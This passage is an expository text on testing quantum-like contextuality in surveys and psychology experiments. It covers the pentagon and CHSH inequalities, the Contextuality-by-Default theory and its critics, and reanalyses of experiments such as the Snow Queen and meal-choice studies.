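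The remedy creates a new problem in the canteen example. Suppose each menu asks whether the customer would enjoy each of its two dishes. "Yes to curry" then picks out the same people on both menus, but neighbouring answers no longer exclude each other, because many customers would enjoy both dishes. Asking whether either dish is the customer's favourite of the five restores the exclusion, but S falls to 1 because each customer has only one favourite. On each menu, 20% of customers name each dish and 60% answer "neither".

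A useful ring has to satisfy both requirements and still allow a high S. Whichever question respondents get, they must be able to hold two shared answers that are not neighbours, but never two neighbouring ones. The evening classes meet these conditions because enrolment is a fact and the timetable prevents clashing enrolments. The conditions are much harder to meet with opinions.

### How physicists identify a shared event

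The physicists' version of the test uses five measurements with two possible outcomes each. Massé (2021) explains in *From the problem of Future Contingents to Peres-Mermin square experiments* that the experimenter must measure each one only alongside others that do not disturb it. Each measurement is compatible with its two neighbours in the ring, so it appears in two contexts. Using the same procedure in both contexts gives the experimenter a reason to treat a given outcome as the same event in each.

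The experimenter also has to check that neighbouring measurements do not disturb each other. *Linear-optical test of quantum contextuality with sequential measurements* (2026) states that, in a test with light, a measurement must give the same statistics in a sequence as it gives alone. Physicists often write the inequality using outcomes of +1 or −1. They multiply each pair of neighbouring outcomes and add the five products, and this sum cannot fall below −3 if the outcomes are predetermined. If two neighbouring outcomes are never both +1, the sum equals 5 − 4S, so the limit of −3 is equivalent to S ≤ 2.

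The immigration and healthcare blocks in Svozil's policy survey contain different items, so the survey does not repeat a procedure in this way. The researcher has to assume that the people with a particular result on one block are the same people who have a particular result on the other.

### Whether two policies can share an answer

Under Svozil's labels, the identity condition requires the people who oppose the prevailing policy on one issue to be exactly those who support it on the next, all the way round the ring. So nobody can support both of two neighbouring policies or oppose both. Almost any electorate will contain loyal government supporters who back all five policies and committed opponents who reject all five, but neither group fits any of the eleven types.

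A polarised electorate would therefore produce a spurious violation. Suppose half the voters support all five policies and half oppose all five. Support and opposition are then both at 50% on every issue, so each supposedly shared answer has the same frequency in both its questions, and S is 2.5. If 10% of voters were moderate on every issue and the rest were split equally between supporting all five policies and opposing all five, S would be 2.25, still slightly above the vector model's limit. Yet every voter in both cases has fixed opinions. With ordinary policy questions, then, the example cannot meet the identity condition, and a total above 2 might only mean that few people were moderate.

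A researcher could try to fix the example by putting the same statement in both blocks. "The government should move money from border control to hospitals" criticises the immigration policy and favours more spending on healthcare, so it could be an option in both questions. But respondents might still choose it only because they preferred it to the other options, as customers did with the curry. The researcher would have to write the five statements so that nobody could accept two neighbouring ones, and have respondents judge each statement on its own.

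One way to check the result is to compare frequencies within groups, because answers that pick out the same people must be equally common in every group, not just in the whole sample. Among customers whose favourite dish is lasagne, nobody chooses curry over lasagne, but half choose curry over pie, so these two answers pick out different people. Similarly, among loyal government supporters, nobody opposes the immigration policy and everyone supports the healthcare policy. The researcher should choose groups in which the two answers seem most likely to differ in frequency, and use an earlier survey to identify them so that the grouping questions don't influence the replies. Equal frequencies in every group would support the identity condition but not prove it, because people who give only the first answer could be matched in each group by equal numbers who give only the second.

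A more direct check is to ask a separate sample two neighbouring questions in succession. If each respondent has a fixed type that answering a question doesn't change, everyone who gives the shared answer to the first question will also give it to the second, and nobody else will. The vector model makes the same prediction, because the first answer leaves the respondent's state either on the shared answer's line or at right angles to it.

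Frequent disagreement would therefore count against using either model for these questions. Svozil gives each respondent only one issue because he expects one issue to affect her views on the next, so some disagreement is likely. Agreement would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because people may remember their first answer and want to be consistent.

The rate of disagreement also determines how large S would have to be to rule out fixed types. If an average of 4% of respondents gave a shared answer to one of the two questions that offer it but not to the other, fixed types could produce an S of up to 2.1. For fixed types to reach √5, that average would have to be about 9.4%.

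## Allowing for questions that influence the answers

Respondents with fixed opinions can push the pentagon sum above 2 if enough of them would give a shared answer to only one of the two questions that offer it. When each person is asked only one question, researchers cannot count these respondents, but they can compare how often people give the shared answer to each question. If the rates differ by 5 percentage points after allowing for sampling error, at least 5% of people would give that answer to only one of the questions.

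Data have **consistent marginals** if each answer to a question is equally frequent in every context where the question is asked. The standard limits on correlations depend on this condition, but survey data usually violate it. **Contextuality-by-Default** (CbD), a theory developed by Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala, raises the limits to allow for the differences in frequency between contexts.

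### Two pairs of yes-no questions

The best-known standard limit is the **CHSH inequality**, which John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published in 1969 for experiments on pairs of particles. Testing it in a survey requires two pairs of yes-no questions, A₁ and A₂, and B₁ and B₂. Each respondent answers one A question and one B question, so there are four contexts.

Score a yes as +1 and a no as −1. The product of a respondent's two answers is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so the average product E in a context is the share of matching pairs minus the share of differing pairs. The inequality adds three of these averages and subtracts the fourth:

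C = E(A₁B₁) + E(A₁B₂) + E(A₂B₁) − E(A₂B₂).

For a respondent with four fixed answers, the corresponding sum is A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂). One bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the sum is 2 or −2. The average over any population therefore lies between −2 and 2, whichever context gets the minus sign.

In vector models where every A question is compatible with every B question, C can be at most 2√2, or about 2.83. *Contextuality analysis of disturbing data cannot preserve core Kochen–Specker principles* (Tezzin, Wolfe and colleagues, 2022) gives frequencies that reach this limit. Every question gets a yes half the time, and the two answers match 85.4% of the time in three contexts and 14.6% of the time in the fourth. The highest arithmetically possible value is 4, which requires answers that always match in three contexts and never match in the fourth.

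### Why survey data break the assumption

The proof of the CHSH inequality assumes that A₂ has the same value whether it is asked with B₁ or with B₂. If everyone says yes to A₁, B₁ and B₂, but says yes to A₂ only when it is asked with B₁, then C is 4, which exceeds even the vector limit. The only influence here is that B₂ makes people say no to A₂. This is visible in the frequencies, because support for A₂ falls from 100% with B₁ to 0% with B₂.

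Real shifts can be almost as large. In a 2013 experiment, Diederik Aerts, Liane Gabora and Sandro Sozzo asked people to choose an animal and a sound to go with it. Cervantes and Dzhafarov point out in *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful* (2017) that 86% chose the tiger over the cat when the sounds on offer were growling and whinnying, but only 23% did when they were snorting and meowing. The experimenters reported a CHSH violation as evidence of contextuality, but *Probabilistic Contextuality in EPR/Bohm-type Systems with Signaling Allowed* (2014) concludes that the shifts were so large that no contextuality remained.

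According to *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making*, behavioural experiments never have consistent marginals. *Classical versus quantum probability* (2018), a comment on a paper by Dzhafarov and Kon, reports that marginals also shifted in every CHSH-type physics experiment for the first thirty years. Quantum theory predicts no such shifts, so physicists could treat them as technical faults and work to remove them. No psychological theory makes this prediction, and it is unclear whether better experiments would remove the shifts or whether they are a basic feature of thinking.

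Dzhafarov and Kujala (2014), in *Generalizing Bell-type and Leggett-Garg-type Inequalities to Systems with Signaling*, object to discarding data with shifts. Under that rule, even a strongly contextual set of results would stop counting as contextual if one frequency moved slightly, so sampling error alone would be enough to disqualify a survey.

### Contextuality-by-Default step by step

CbD replaces the demand that a question have the same answer in every context with a weaker one.

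1. Treat the same question in two contexts as two variables. "Clinton, asked first" and "Clinton, asked second" are different variables, and no respondent supplies both.
2. For each question, work out how often its two versions could agree if everyone had an answer for both. If the shares saying yes are p and p′, they can agree at most 1 − |p − p′| of the time.
3. Ask whether a single joint distribution over all the variables can reproduce the answers observed in each context and also make every pair of versions agree this often.

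A **coupling** is a joint distribution imposed on variables that nobody observed together. The data are noncontextual if the coupling in step 3 exists. Otherwise they are contextual, because the answers to some question must differ between contexts more often than the question's answer frequencies require. For a finite set of questions and answers, linear programming can determine whether the coupling exists.

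*True Contextuality* gives an invented example with two questions asked in both orders. In the first order, half of the people say yes to both questions and half say no to both. In the second order, 75% say yes to question 1 and 50% say yes to question 2. Since 50% say yes to question 2 in both orders, its answers can always agree across the two orders. The answers to question 1 can agree at most 75% of the time, because 50% say yes in the first order and 75% in the second.

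In the first order, the answers to questions 1 and 2 always match. If the answer to question 2 is also the same in both orders, then the answer to question 1 in the first order always equals the answer to question 2 in the second. It must also equal the answer to question 1 in the second order 75% of the time, so the two answers in the second order must match exactly 75% of the time. If only 55% of respondents gave matching answers in that order, no coupling would meet all the requirements, and the data would be contextual.

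### The criterion for a ring

In a ring of n yes-no questions, each context consists of two neighbouring questions. Kujala and Dzhafarov proved in 2016 that the data are contextual exactly when

D = s − (n − 2) − Δ > 0.

The number s measures how far the correlations conflict with one another. It is the largest total we can get by giving the average product in each context a plus or minus sign, with an odd number of minus signs, and adding the results.

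The second term, n − 2, is the highest total that fixed answers allow. Each answer occurs in two contexts, so all n products multiply to +1, which means an even number of them are negative. Their signs therefore cannot all match a pattern with an odd number of minus signs, so at least one term in the total is −1.

The third term, Δ, adds up the change in each question's average answer between its two contexts. On the +1 and −1 scale, each change is 2|p − p′|, where p and p′ are the shares of respondents saying yes in the two contexts. A respondent who changes one answer between contexts can bring her total up to n, which is 2 more than fixed answers allow. At least |p − p′| of respondents must change their answer to a given question, and the assumption of maximal agreement means that no more do. Δ is therefore the most that these changes can add to the total.

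With four questions and no shifts, the criterion is the CHSH inequality. For the respondents who turn against A₂ when they are also asked B₂, s is 4 and Δ is 2, so D = 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 and the data are noncontextual. For the council's three questions, where each respondent says yes to exactly one of the two questions she is asked, D = 3 − 1 − 0 = 2, the highest possible value.

Kang shows that when two questions are asked in both orders, the data are contextual only if the two disagreement rates differ by more than the total shift in the two ratings. In the Gallup poll, the disagreement rates were 22.1% and 22.5%, a difference of 0.004. Clinton's rating moved by 0.07 and Gore's by 0.08, a total of 0.15. The poll therefore shows no contextuality, and D is about −0.29.

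The joint answers confirm the total, even though they have a different base from the ratings. The two men's shares of yes answers add up to 1.201 when Clinton comes first (2 × 0.490 + 0.221) and 1.351 when Gore does (2 × 0.563 + 0.225), a difference of 0.15.

Any data that satisfy the QQ equality have a gap of zero and so are noncontextual under CbD. The standard vector model's predictions for two yes-no questions asked in both orders always satisfy this equality, so a respondent can behave exactly as the model describes without showing any contextuality.

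### The five-question version

In the ring of five, each question is a context. Each shared answer is a yes-no variable (whether the respondent gave that answer) and occurs in two contexts. Let pⱼ and pⱼ′ be the observed frequencies of shared answer j in its two contexts.

A respondent cannot give both shared answers to a question. If their frequencies there are a and b, a share a + b of respondents give exactly one of them, so the average product is 1 − 2(a + b). Giving all five contexts a minus sign makes s equal to twice the sum of all ten frequencies, minus 5. Since Δ is twice the sum of the differences |pⱼ − pⱼ′|, the condition D > 0 becomes

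Σ(pⱼ + pⱼ′ − |pⱼ − pⱼ′|) > 4.

Each bracket is twice the smaller of the two frequencies. The data are therefore contextual when

**Σ min(pⱼ, pⱼ′) > 2.**

For D to be positive, the sum must still exceed 2 when each shared answer's probability is replaced with the smaller of its two observed values. Five minus signs give the largest total whenever the two shared answers in each question have a combined probability above one half. If any question falls below that, another choice of signs may give a larger total, but it cannot make D positive as long as neighbouring answers exclude each other.

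The result also follows from the argument for fixed types. Under maximal agreement, the share of people who would give answer j to both of its questions is the smaller of that answer's two frequencies. As before, each person can do this for at most two of the five answers, so the shares add up to at most 2.

Here are two invented surveys. Every question lists first the answer it shares with the question before.

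| Shared answer | Survey A: listed first | Survey A: listed second | Survey B: listed first | Survey B: listed second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| **Sum of the averages (S)** | **2.23** | | **2.23** | |
| **Sum of the smaller values** | **2.18** | | **1.93** | |

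Averaging the two frequencies gives S = 2.23 in both surveys. In survey A, the smaller frequencies add up to 0.44 + 0.43 + 0.44 + 0.45 + 0.42 = 2.18, so the result is contextual, with D = 4 × 0.18 = 0.72. In survey B, each answer is 12 points more popular when it is listed first. The smaller frequencies add up to 1.93, which is below 2, so a habit of choosing the first option could explain why S exceeds 2.

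The sum of the smaller values equals S minus half the total shift. Even if S reached √5, an average shift of 9.4 points per answer would cancel the excess. In the previous section, the same figure was the share of respondents who would have to give a shared answer to only one of the questions that offer it. CbD assumes that this share is no larger than the shift in frequencies, and most of the dispute over the theory is about that assumption.

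### Whether to assume maximal agreement

Yearsley and Halliwell (2019), in *Contextuality in Human Decision Making in the Presence of Direct Influences*, reject the assumption. They discuss a task from *True Contextuality* in which each person chose options for two of a meal's three courses and had to make one high in calories and the other low. CbD classifies the results as contextual, but Yearsley and Halliwell point out that people could choose one option at random and then take the opposite for the other course, as the council's residents might.

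A joint distribution for all six variables, two for each course, reproduces this behaviour. In this distribution, the two versions of each course are independent, so they agree only half the time, even though their equal frequencies would allow them to always agree. Yearsley and Halliwell extend the model to unequal frequencies and fit the observed results. The data therefore have a classical joint distribution, which is ruled out only if the two versions of each course are required to agree as often as possible.

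Dzhafarov and Kujala (2023), in *Contextuality with disturbance and without*, treat maximal agreement as one of many possible rules. They require a rule to pick exactly one coupling for each question, and to make the question's versions identical when their frequencies are equal. For example, a rule for answers on an ordered scale could match people's ranks instead. All such rules give the same results as the standard definition when marginals are consistent, but they may give different results for real survey data.

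*A Quantum-Inspired Analysis of Human Disambiguation Processes* (2024) describes another method, which does not couple the versions of a question. It splits the data into a part with consistent marginals, made as large as possible, and a remainder. The size of the remainder, called the signalling fraction, measures how far the marginals are from being consistent. The data count as contextual if this amount of signalling is too small to allow a classical explanation.

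Tezzin and colleagues prove that every extension of contextuality to inconsistent marginals has to give up at least one of four principles:

- Data in which every answer is certain in its context are noncontextual.
- Discarding information cannot create contextuality.
- Calculating a new answer from recorded ones cannot create contextuality.
- Combining two unrelated noncontextual sets of data cannot create contextuality.

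CbD breaks the third, as a simplified version of one step in their proof shows. Suppose half of respondents say yes to question 1 in each of two contexts. Independently of their answer to question 1, 85% say yes to question 2 in one context and 15% in the other. The answers to the two questions differ half the time in both contexts, so the gap is 0. The shift is 0.70, so there is no contextuality under CbD.

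The second answer can instead be recorded as "same as the first" or "different from the first" without losing any information. "Same" then has a frequency of 50% in both contexts, so the shift disappears. But people who said yes to question 1 are recorded as "same" 85% of the time in one context and 15% in the other. If "same" counts as a yes, the disagreement rates are 15% and 85%. The gap is 0.70 and the shift is 0, so CbD now classifies the identical replies as contextual.

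Dzhafarov and Kujala reply that principles of this kind concern how one writes the data down. They prove that any data can be rewritten with consistent marginals so that the standard definition gives the same result as CbD. For the Gallup poll, the rewriting treats Clinton first, Clinton second, Gore first and Gore second as four separate questions. The two question orders supply two contexts. Two artificial contexts pair the two versions of each question, which agree 93% of the time for Clinton and 92% for Gore. The four contexts form a ring with consistent marginals, and C is 0.86 + 0.84 + 0.558 − 0.55 = 1.71. This is 0.29 below the CHSH limit, the same shortfall that CbD found. Dzhafarov and Kujala conclude that nobody can consistently accept the standard notion while rejecting the extended one on substantive grounds.

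In his rejoinder, *On Principles and Representations for Extended Contextuality*, Jones (2024) points out that the artificial contexts contain joint distributions nobody observed. He also argues that a principle can change its meaning when the data are rewritten, and that the same rewriting would defend almost any extension, however arbitrary. The Gallup example supports him, because the figures of 93% and 92% come from assuming maximal agreement, so the rewritten poll cannot justify that assumption. The proof shows that CbD is mathematically coherent, but a survey researcher still needs a psychological reason to think that respondents change their answers as little as possible.

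### Influences that cancel in the frequencies

Harald Atmanspacher and Thomas Filk object that CbD allows only for influences that change the frequencies. A context might turn some people's yes into a no and an equal number of other people's no into a yes, which would leave the frequencies the same. Yearsley and Halliwell compare this with two coins that each come up heads half the time but always match when tossed together. Each coin's average stays the same, so you cannot tell from the averages that one influences the other.

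Jones (2019), in *Relating Causal and Probabilistic Approaches to Contextuality*, makes the objection precise. He defines the direct influence on a question as the proportion of hidden states in which changing the context changes the answer. An influence is "hidden" if it moves some states towards an answer and others away from it. He proves that data are contextual under CbD if and only if every causal model of them contains hidden influences.

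His example is a ring of four questions in which neighbouring questions always get matching answers, except the first and fourth, which never do. Half the respondents normally say yes to everything, and half say no. All of them reverse their usual answer to the fourth question when it is paired with the first. Every question still gets a yes half the time, so Δ is 0 and D is 2. In a variant with the same matches and mismatches, the shares of yes answers differ between contexts by one sixth to one third. Six equally common types of respondent can then produce the results, with each question's answers changing in only one direction between its contexts, and D falls to 0.

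The ring of five has the same weakness. In *Quantum contextuality from measurement invasiveness*, Navoni, Genoni and Smirne (2025) start from fixed classical values and let each joint measurement alter them at random. They work out which alterations keep the marginals consistent, and show that the results can still exceed the classical limit under these alterations. They propose measuring contextuality by the smallest alteration needed to reproduce the results.

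Cervantes and Dzhafarov accept that hidden influences are possible but invoke a "no-conspiracy" principle against them. They say that all the examples they know of are artificial constructions, and that even slight modifications to these examples reveal the hidden influences. They add that CbD uses "direct influence" as a mathematical term for a difference in frequencies, not as a claim about psychological mechanisms.

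This defence is weaker for surveys than for physics. The canteen customers have fixed rankings, yet moving curry from one menu to the other makes a sixth of all customers switch to it and another sixth switch away from it. People who compare options naturally change their choices in both directions, so this cancellation isn't conspiratorial. It also doesn't have to be exact. Since every customer takes one of the two dishes, S stays at 2.5, and the smaller values add up to more than 2 as long as the average shift is below 20 points. A slight change in the mix of rankings would reveal some influence, but far too little to change the conclusion.

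Tezzin and colleagues make a similar point about physical experiments. They call the assumption of the smallest possible influence "tenuous", because once we know an influence exists, it is hard to argue that it cannot be stronger than the frequencies show.

### What the property means

According to *True Contextuality*, a contextual result in CbD means that the responses to a question in different contexts differ in identity by more than their frequencies require. Responses can differ in identity even when their frequencies match, just as two fair coins are separate coins that land heads equally often. CbD uses only classical probability. Dzhafarov and his colleagues do not offer it as a theory of how people answer, and ordinary psychological models can produce both contextual and noncontextual data.

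One such model in *True Contextuality* gives each person a hidden yes-or-no answer to every question. If the two hidden answers break the instructions, as two high-calorie courses would, the person chooses at random between the permitted combinations. With suitable proportions of the eight possible hidden states, the model reproduces the results of the meals task exactly, without any quantum-like component.

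Cervantes and Dzhafarov call the contextual part of the dependence non-causal. They compare it to being the brightest star in the sky, which a star can stop being when another brightens, even though nothing has acted on it. But a survey respondent reads both questions in a context, so a causal explanation is always available. Critics therefore say that contextuality adds nothing once marginals are inconsistent, because a hidden-variable model then has to let answers depend on context anyway. Dzhafarov and Kujala reply that listing what an answer depends on does not distinguish the ways it may depend on context.

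Jones's theorem provides such a distinction and gives the clearest interpretation of a survey result. A positive D rules out every model in which changing the other questions asked with a question either has no effect on people's answers to it or shifts them in only one direction. It does not rule out models in which the change shifts some people's answers one way and other people's answers the other way. Dzhafarov (2018), in *On Joint Distributions, Counterfactual Values, and Hidden Variables in Understanding Contextuality*, likewise argues that a coupling can itself serve as a hidden variable, so the test concerns which hidden variables are allowed, not whether any exist.

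Yearsley and Halliwell conclude that a researcher with contextual data can either accept a classical model with influences that cannot be observed in the survey or use a contextual model built only from observed quantities. They doubt that any psychological experiment could force a researcher to use the contextual model, because psychology has no equivalent of the physical principle that distant particles cannot influence each other.

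## What contextuality experiments with people have found

Early experiments that seemed to show contextuality in human choices no longer did once researchers accounted for shifts in the answer frequencies. Later experiments found contextuality even after this correction, but most of them restricted which answers respondents could combine. These results are therefore weaker evidence about the respondents if the restrictions largely determined the outcome.

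### Early tests and their reanalysis

In the animal experiment by Aerts, Gabora and Sozzo, 81 participants each chose an animal and a sound in all four contexts. *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?* gives their choices in full. In the averages below, the first option in each pair counts as +1 and the second as −1.

| Animals | Sounds | Most popular combination | Average product |
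|---|---|---|---|
| Horse or bear | Growls or whinnies | Horse whinnies (63%) | −0.78 |
| Tiger or cat | Growls or whinnies | Tiger growls (78%) | 0.65 |
| Tiger or cat | Snorts or meows | Cat meows (67%) | 0.63 |
| Horse or bear | Snorts or meows | Horse snorts (59%) | 0.36 |

Reversing the sign of the first average and adding the other three gives 2.42, which is above the CHSH limit of 2. But people were mostly matching animals to the noises they make. When the animals were a tiger and a cat, 86% chose growling over whinnying, compared with 31% when they were a horse and a bear. The share choosing snorting rose from 25% with the tiger and cat to 89% with the horse and bear. The shifts add up to Δ = 3.78, so D is −3.36. With shifts this large, even perfect correlations would have left D below zero.

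Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala applied the same correction to several other experiments. In one, by Asano and colleagues, people looked at Schröder's staircase, a drawing in which either of two surfaces can seem to be in front. Three groups of about 50 people saw it at eleven angles, in ascending, descending or random order. For the three middle angles, D was −1.23.

Another experiment used 23 ambiguous phrases such as "apple chip", which could mean a snack or a computer part. The experimenters first showed people words such as "banana" or "circuit" to nudge them towards one meaning, and between 61 and 65 people interpreted each phrase in each context. D ranged from −2.88 to −0.42. Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala also reanalysed seven experiments from their laboratory, in which a few participants each adjusted a figure on a screen 1,000 to 2,000 times to match another. They converted the adjustments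 into two-way answers using every cut-off they could, which in some cases gave millions of versions of the same data, and D was never positive.

Of 73 pairs of poll questions asked in both orders, only one gave a positive D that was hard to attribute to sampling error (D = 0.063, p = 0.008). With 73 tests, at least one p-value below 0.01 would occur by chance about half the time. Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala proposed as a working hypothesis that human behaviour is never contextual in the CbD sense. They added that this would not count against quantum-like models, since the standard vector model also predicts no contextuality in such polls.

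### The Snow Queen experiment

Cervantes and Dzhafarov suspected that the correlations in the earlier experiments had been too weak to outweigh the shifts. An experimenter can do little about the shifts, so they tried to make the correlations as strong as possible. They told respondents about four characters from Hans Christian Andersen's story *The Snow Queen*. The Snow Queen and Gerda are beautiful, while the Troll and the old Finn woman are unattractive. Gerda and the Finn woman are kind, and the other two are evil. They then asked respondents to choose one of two characters and one of two characteristics so that the choices fit the story.

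The experiment ran online in January 2017, and 1,799 people completed it. Each person saw only one of the four contexts, unlike the participants in the animal experiment. Someone who faced the same choice twice would probably remember their first answer and either repeat it or deliberately change it.

| Characters | Characteristics | Respondents | Choices among those who followed the story |
|---|---|---|---|
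| Gerda or Troll | Beautiful or unattractive | 447 | Gerda, beautiful 89%; Troll, unattractive 11% |
| Gerda or Troll | Kind or evil | 453 | Gerda, kind 84%; Troll, evil 16% |
| Snow Queen or Finn woman | Beautiful or unattractive | 446 | Snow Queen, beautiful 84%; Finn woman, unattractive 16% |
| Snow Queen or Finn woman | Kind or evil | 453 | Snow Queen, evil 63%; Finn woman, kind 37% |

Just over 8% of respondents chose a combination that the story ruled out. Among the rest, D was 0.45, with a 99.99% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.67. Including everyone reduced D to 0.28, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.51. The data were therefore contextual in both cases, although the shifts were still large. "Kind", for example, fell from 84% when the characters were Gerda and the Troll to 37% when they were the Snow Queen and the Finn woman.

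Cervantes and Dzhafarov interpret the result to mean that the meanings of "kind" and "evil" depend on the characters offered, and that direct influences explain only part of this dependence. They concede that psychology has no terms for distinguishing the two parts.

### Six experiments with everyday choices

One possible criticism was that characters and characteristics are too different to be treated as comparable choices, so *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* paired choices of the same kind. In February 2018, Basieva and colleagues recruited 6,192 people online to advise a fictional Alice. Each person took part in all six experiments, in random order, and saw one randomly chosen context in each.

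| Experiment | Choices, offered two at a time | Alice's rule | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | Starter, main course, dessert | One high-calorie, one low-calorie | 1.36 |
| Clothes | Skirt, blouse, jacket | One plain, one fancy | 1.44 |
| Presents | Book, toy bear, construction set | One expensive, one cheaper | 1.55 |
| Exercises | Arms, back, legs | One hard, one easy | 1.22 |
| Directions | Four forks in a path | Two directions as similar as possible | 0.76 |
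| Coloured figures | Four pairs of figures | Two figures of similar colour | −0.98 |

The first five results were contextual and the last was not. In each case, the 99.99% confidence interval lay entirely on one side of zero. The software did not let anyone continue with a combination that broke Alice's rule. Basieva and colleagues explain that in an online experiment they could not have told honest mistakes from deliberate disregard of the instructions.

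In the meals experiment, nearly all of the shift came from the dessert. About 35% of people chose soup over salad, whether the other course was the main course or the dessert. The share choosing the burger was almost as stable, at 65% and 66%. But only 34% chose cake over coffee when the other course was the main, compared with 65% when it was the starter. The shifts across all three courses add up to Δ = 0.64.

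### What the instructions decide

When everybody follows the rules, the experimenter knows the correlations in advance. They have the largest possible value of s, which is 3 for three choices and 4 for four, so the criterion reduces to

D = 2 − Δ.

The outcome then depends only on how much the share of respondents choosing each option changes between contexts. If respondents chose at random between the two permitted combinations, these shares would not change on average, and D would be 2, its maximum.

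The rules themselves make fixed answers impossible. With three choices, as with the council's three questions, at least two of any three fixed answers must match. The Snow Queen story creates a similar contradiction between "kind" and "evil". Choosing Gerda means choosing both "beautiful" and "kind", but choosing "beautiful" means choosing the Snow Queen, and choosing her means choosing "evil".

Anyone who follows the rules in every context must therefore change at least one answer between contexts. The data can only show whether these changes cancel out in the totals. Among the Snow Queen respondents who followed the story, the shifts in the four choices add up to 0.77 changes per person. The rules require at least one, so changes in opposite directions must account for at least the remaining 0.23, which is half of D.

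A vector model cannot follow such rules perfectly either. It represents each choice by an operator that leaves the "high-calorie" part of the state vector unchanged and reverses the "low-calorie" part. If two choices always get opposite answers, their operators must have opposite effects on the state. The starter's and dessert's operators must both have the opposite effect to the main course's, so they must have the same effect as each other. But the rules also require the starter and dessert to get opposite answers, so their operators must have opposite effects, which is impossible. These experiments therefore count as much against a vector model with one operator per choice as against fixed types.

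Cervantes and Dzhafarov call their D of 0.45 moderate because it is below 0.83, the most that a vector model allows when there are no shifts. They caution that it is unclear how this limit applies when there are shifts. In their data, D is moderate only because the shifts are large. The correlations far exceed what a vector model allows, since s is about 3.35 even with the incorrect answers included, and the limit is 2.83.

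Both research teams anticipated the objection that their instructions had determined the result. Cervantes and Dzhafarov raised or lowered each share in their table by seven percentage points, while keeping every answer consistent with the story. D fell to −0.004, although the new table looked much like the old one. They also calculated that about two thirds of tables would be noncontextual if the four shares were drawn at random, with all values equally likely. Basieva and colleagues point to the coloured figures, where the correlations were also at their maximum but the result was negative.

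These arguments show that the design does not guarantee a positive D, but a positive D may still reflect only a lack of strong, shifting preferences. In a three-choice experiment, D cannot be negative if no permitted combination attracts more than two thirds of respondents. No combination exceeded that limit in the meals, clothes and presents experiments, and one exceeded it only slightly, at 69%, in the exercises experiment. With the coloured figures, 82% chose one combination in one context and 85% chose one in another. Treating all shares as equally likely makes such lopsided results more common than they would be if people had little reason to prefer either option.

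Basieva and colleagues suggest that contextuality in their design partly reflects how much respondents disagree. If everyone in each context agreed on what Alice should choose, D would be 0 or −4 in a three-choice experiment. If opinion were evenly divided in every context, D would be 2.

The negative result with the coloured figures refutes a simple classical model of how people choose, which Basieva and colleagues consider. In this model, people first form a private answer to each choice independently, then change one of the two at random if the combination breaks the rule. The model always produces contextual data, which the experiment did not find. But a more flexible classical model, in which the private answers can be correlated, can produce either contextual or non-contextual data.

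With five questions, removing the unshared answers would raise S to 2.5 and again make D equal to 2 − Δ, whatever the respondents were like. The pentagon sum can test respondents only if they are free to give the unshared answers.

### Testing one observer thousands of times

The online experiments combined the answers of many people, each of whom answered once per experiment. *True contextuality in a Psychophysical Experiment* (Cervantes and Dzhafarov, 2018) tested whether one person's behaviour could be contextual. People remember their answers when a question about a story is repeated, so the experiment used images too similar for an observer to recognise individually.

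Three graduate students, including Cervantes, looked at two circles side by side. Each circle had a dot at its centre or four pixels above, below, left or right of the centre. The observers pressed two keys to say where they thought the dots were, and they could give any combination of answers. The five possible positions in each circle gave 25 contexts, and each observer completed at least 20 sessions of about 380 trials, or roughly 300 trials per context.

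The results were contextual for all three observers. *Exploration of Contextuality in a Psychophysical Double-Detection Experiment* (2016) described an earlier version of the experiment, which asked only whether each dot was in the centre and produced data that were not contextual. The new version allowed five answers, which changed what the researchers were testing.

CbD analyses a question with more than two answers by splitting the answers into two groups in every possible way. With five answers, there are 15 such splits. The data are noncontextual only if the versions of a question in different contexts can agree as often as possible on every split at once. Cervantes and Dzhafarov used a theorem that the data are contextual if one context makes at least two answers more frequent and at least two others less frequent. They found this pattern for all three observers, and it persisted in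 all 100,000 resamples of each observer's data.

The shortcut does not use the correlations between answers. Suppose a survey asks which issue matters most, and an earlier question affects the replies as follows.

| Context | Economy | Crime | Health | Schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a question about wages | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| After a question about children | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |

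"Economy or health" and "economy or schools" each have 50% in both contexts. Maximal agreement therefore requires that nobody move into or out of either pair. Anyone who leaves the economy would have to switch to health to stay in the first pair and to schools to stay in the second. Nobody can do both, so CbD classifies the data as contextual, although an ordinary influence of the earlier question would explain them.

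Cervantes and Dzhafarov acknowledge that the shortcut works only when direct influences are present, and that the relationship between direct influences and contextuality is poorly understood for questions with several answers. Their experiment is good evidence that each observer's judgement of one dot depended on the other dot's position. This result is not comparable to a positive D in a ring of yes-no questions, where shifts make contextuality harder to find.

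### Changes of mind over time

The **temporal Bell inequality**, also called the Leggett–Garg inequality, applies to answers given at different times. Suppose a juror always has a definite verdict, guilty or innocent. If her verdict differs between the start and the end of a trial, it must have changed before or after the halfway point. The share of jurors whose verdicts differ between the start and the end therefore cannot exceed the share who change in the first half plus the share who change in the second.

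*Temporal Bell inequalities in cognition* (Waddup, Yearsley and colleagues, 2023) tested this with an invented murder trial. Participants had to assume at first that the suspect was innocent, then read one piece of prosecution evidence for each of two days. Asking for a verdict after the first day might have influenced the verdict after the second, so the researchers asked each participant only whether the verdict had changed over one of three periods, which were the first day, the second day and the two days together.

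| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed between start and day 2 | 7 of 91 | 14 of 82 |
| Changed between start and day 1 | 2 of 107 | 4 of 108 |
| Changed between day 1 and day 2 | 7 of 95 | 4 of 85 |
| Excess over the classical limit | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.10 to 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.19 |

The first experiment showed no sign of a violation. The second used different evidence on the first day (a previous conviction for violent disorder) and a more careful explanation that only a change of verdict counted. Its result exceeded the limit by the equivalent of about seven people, but the interval for the excess just includes zero.

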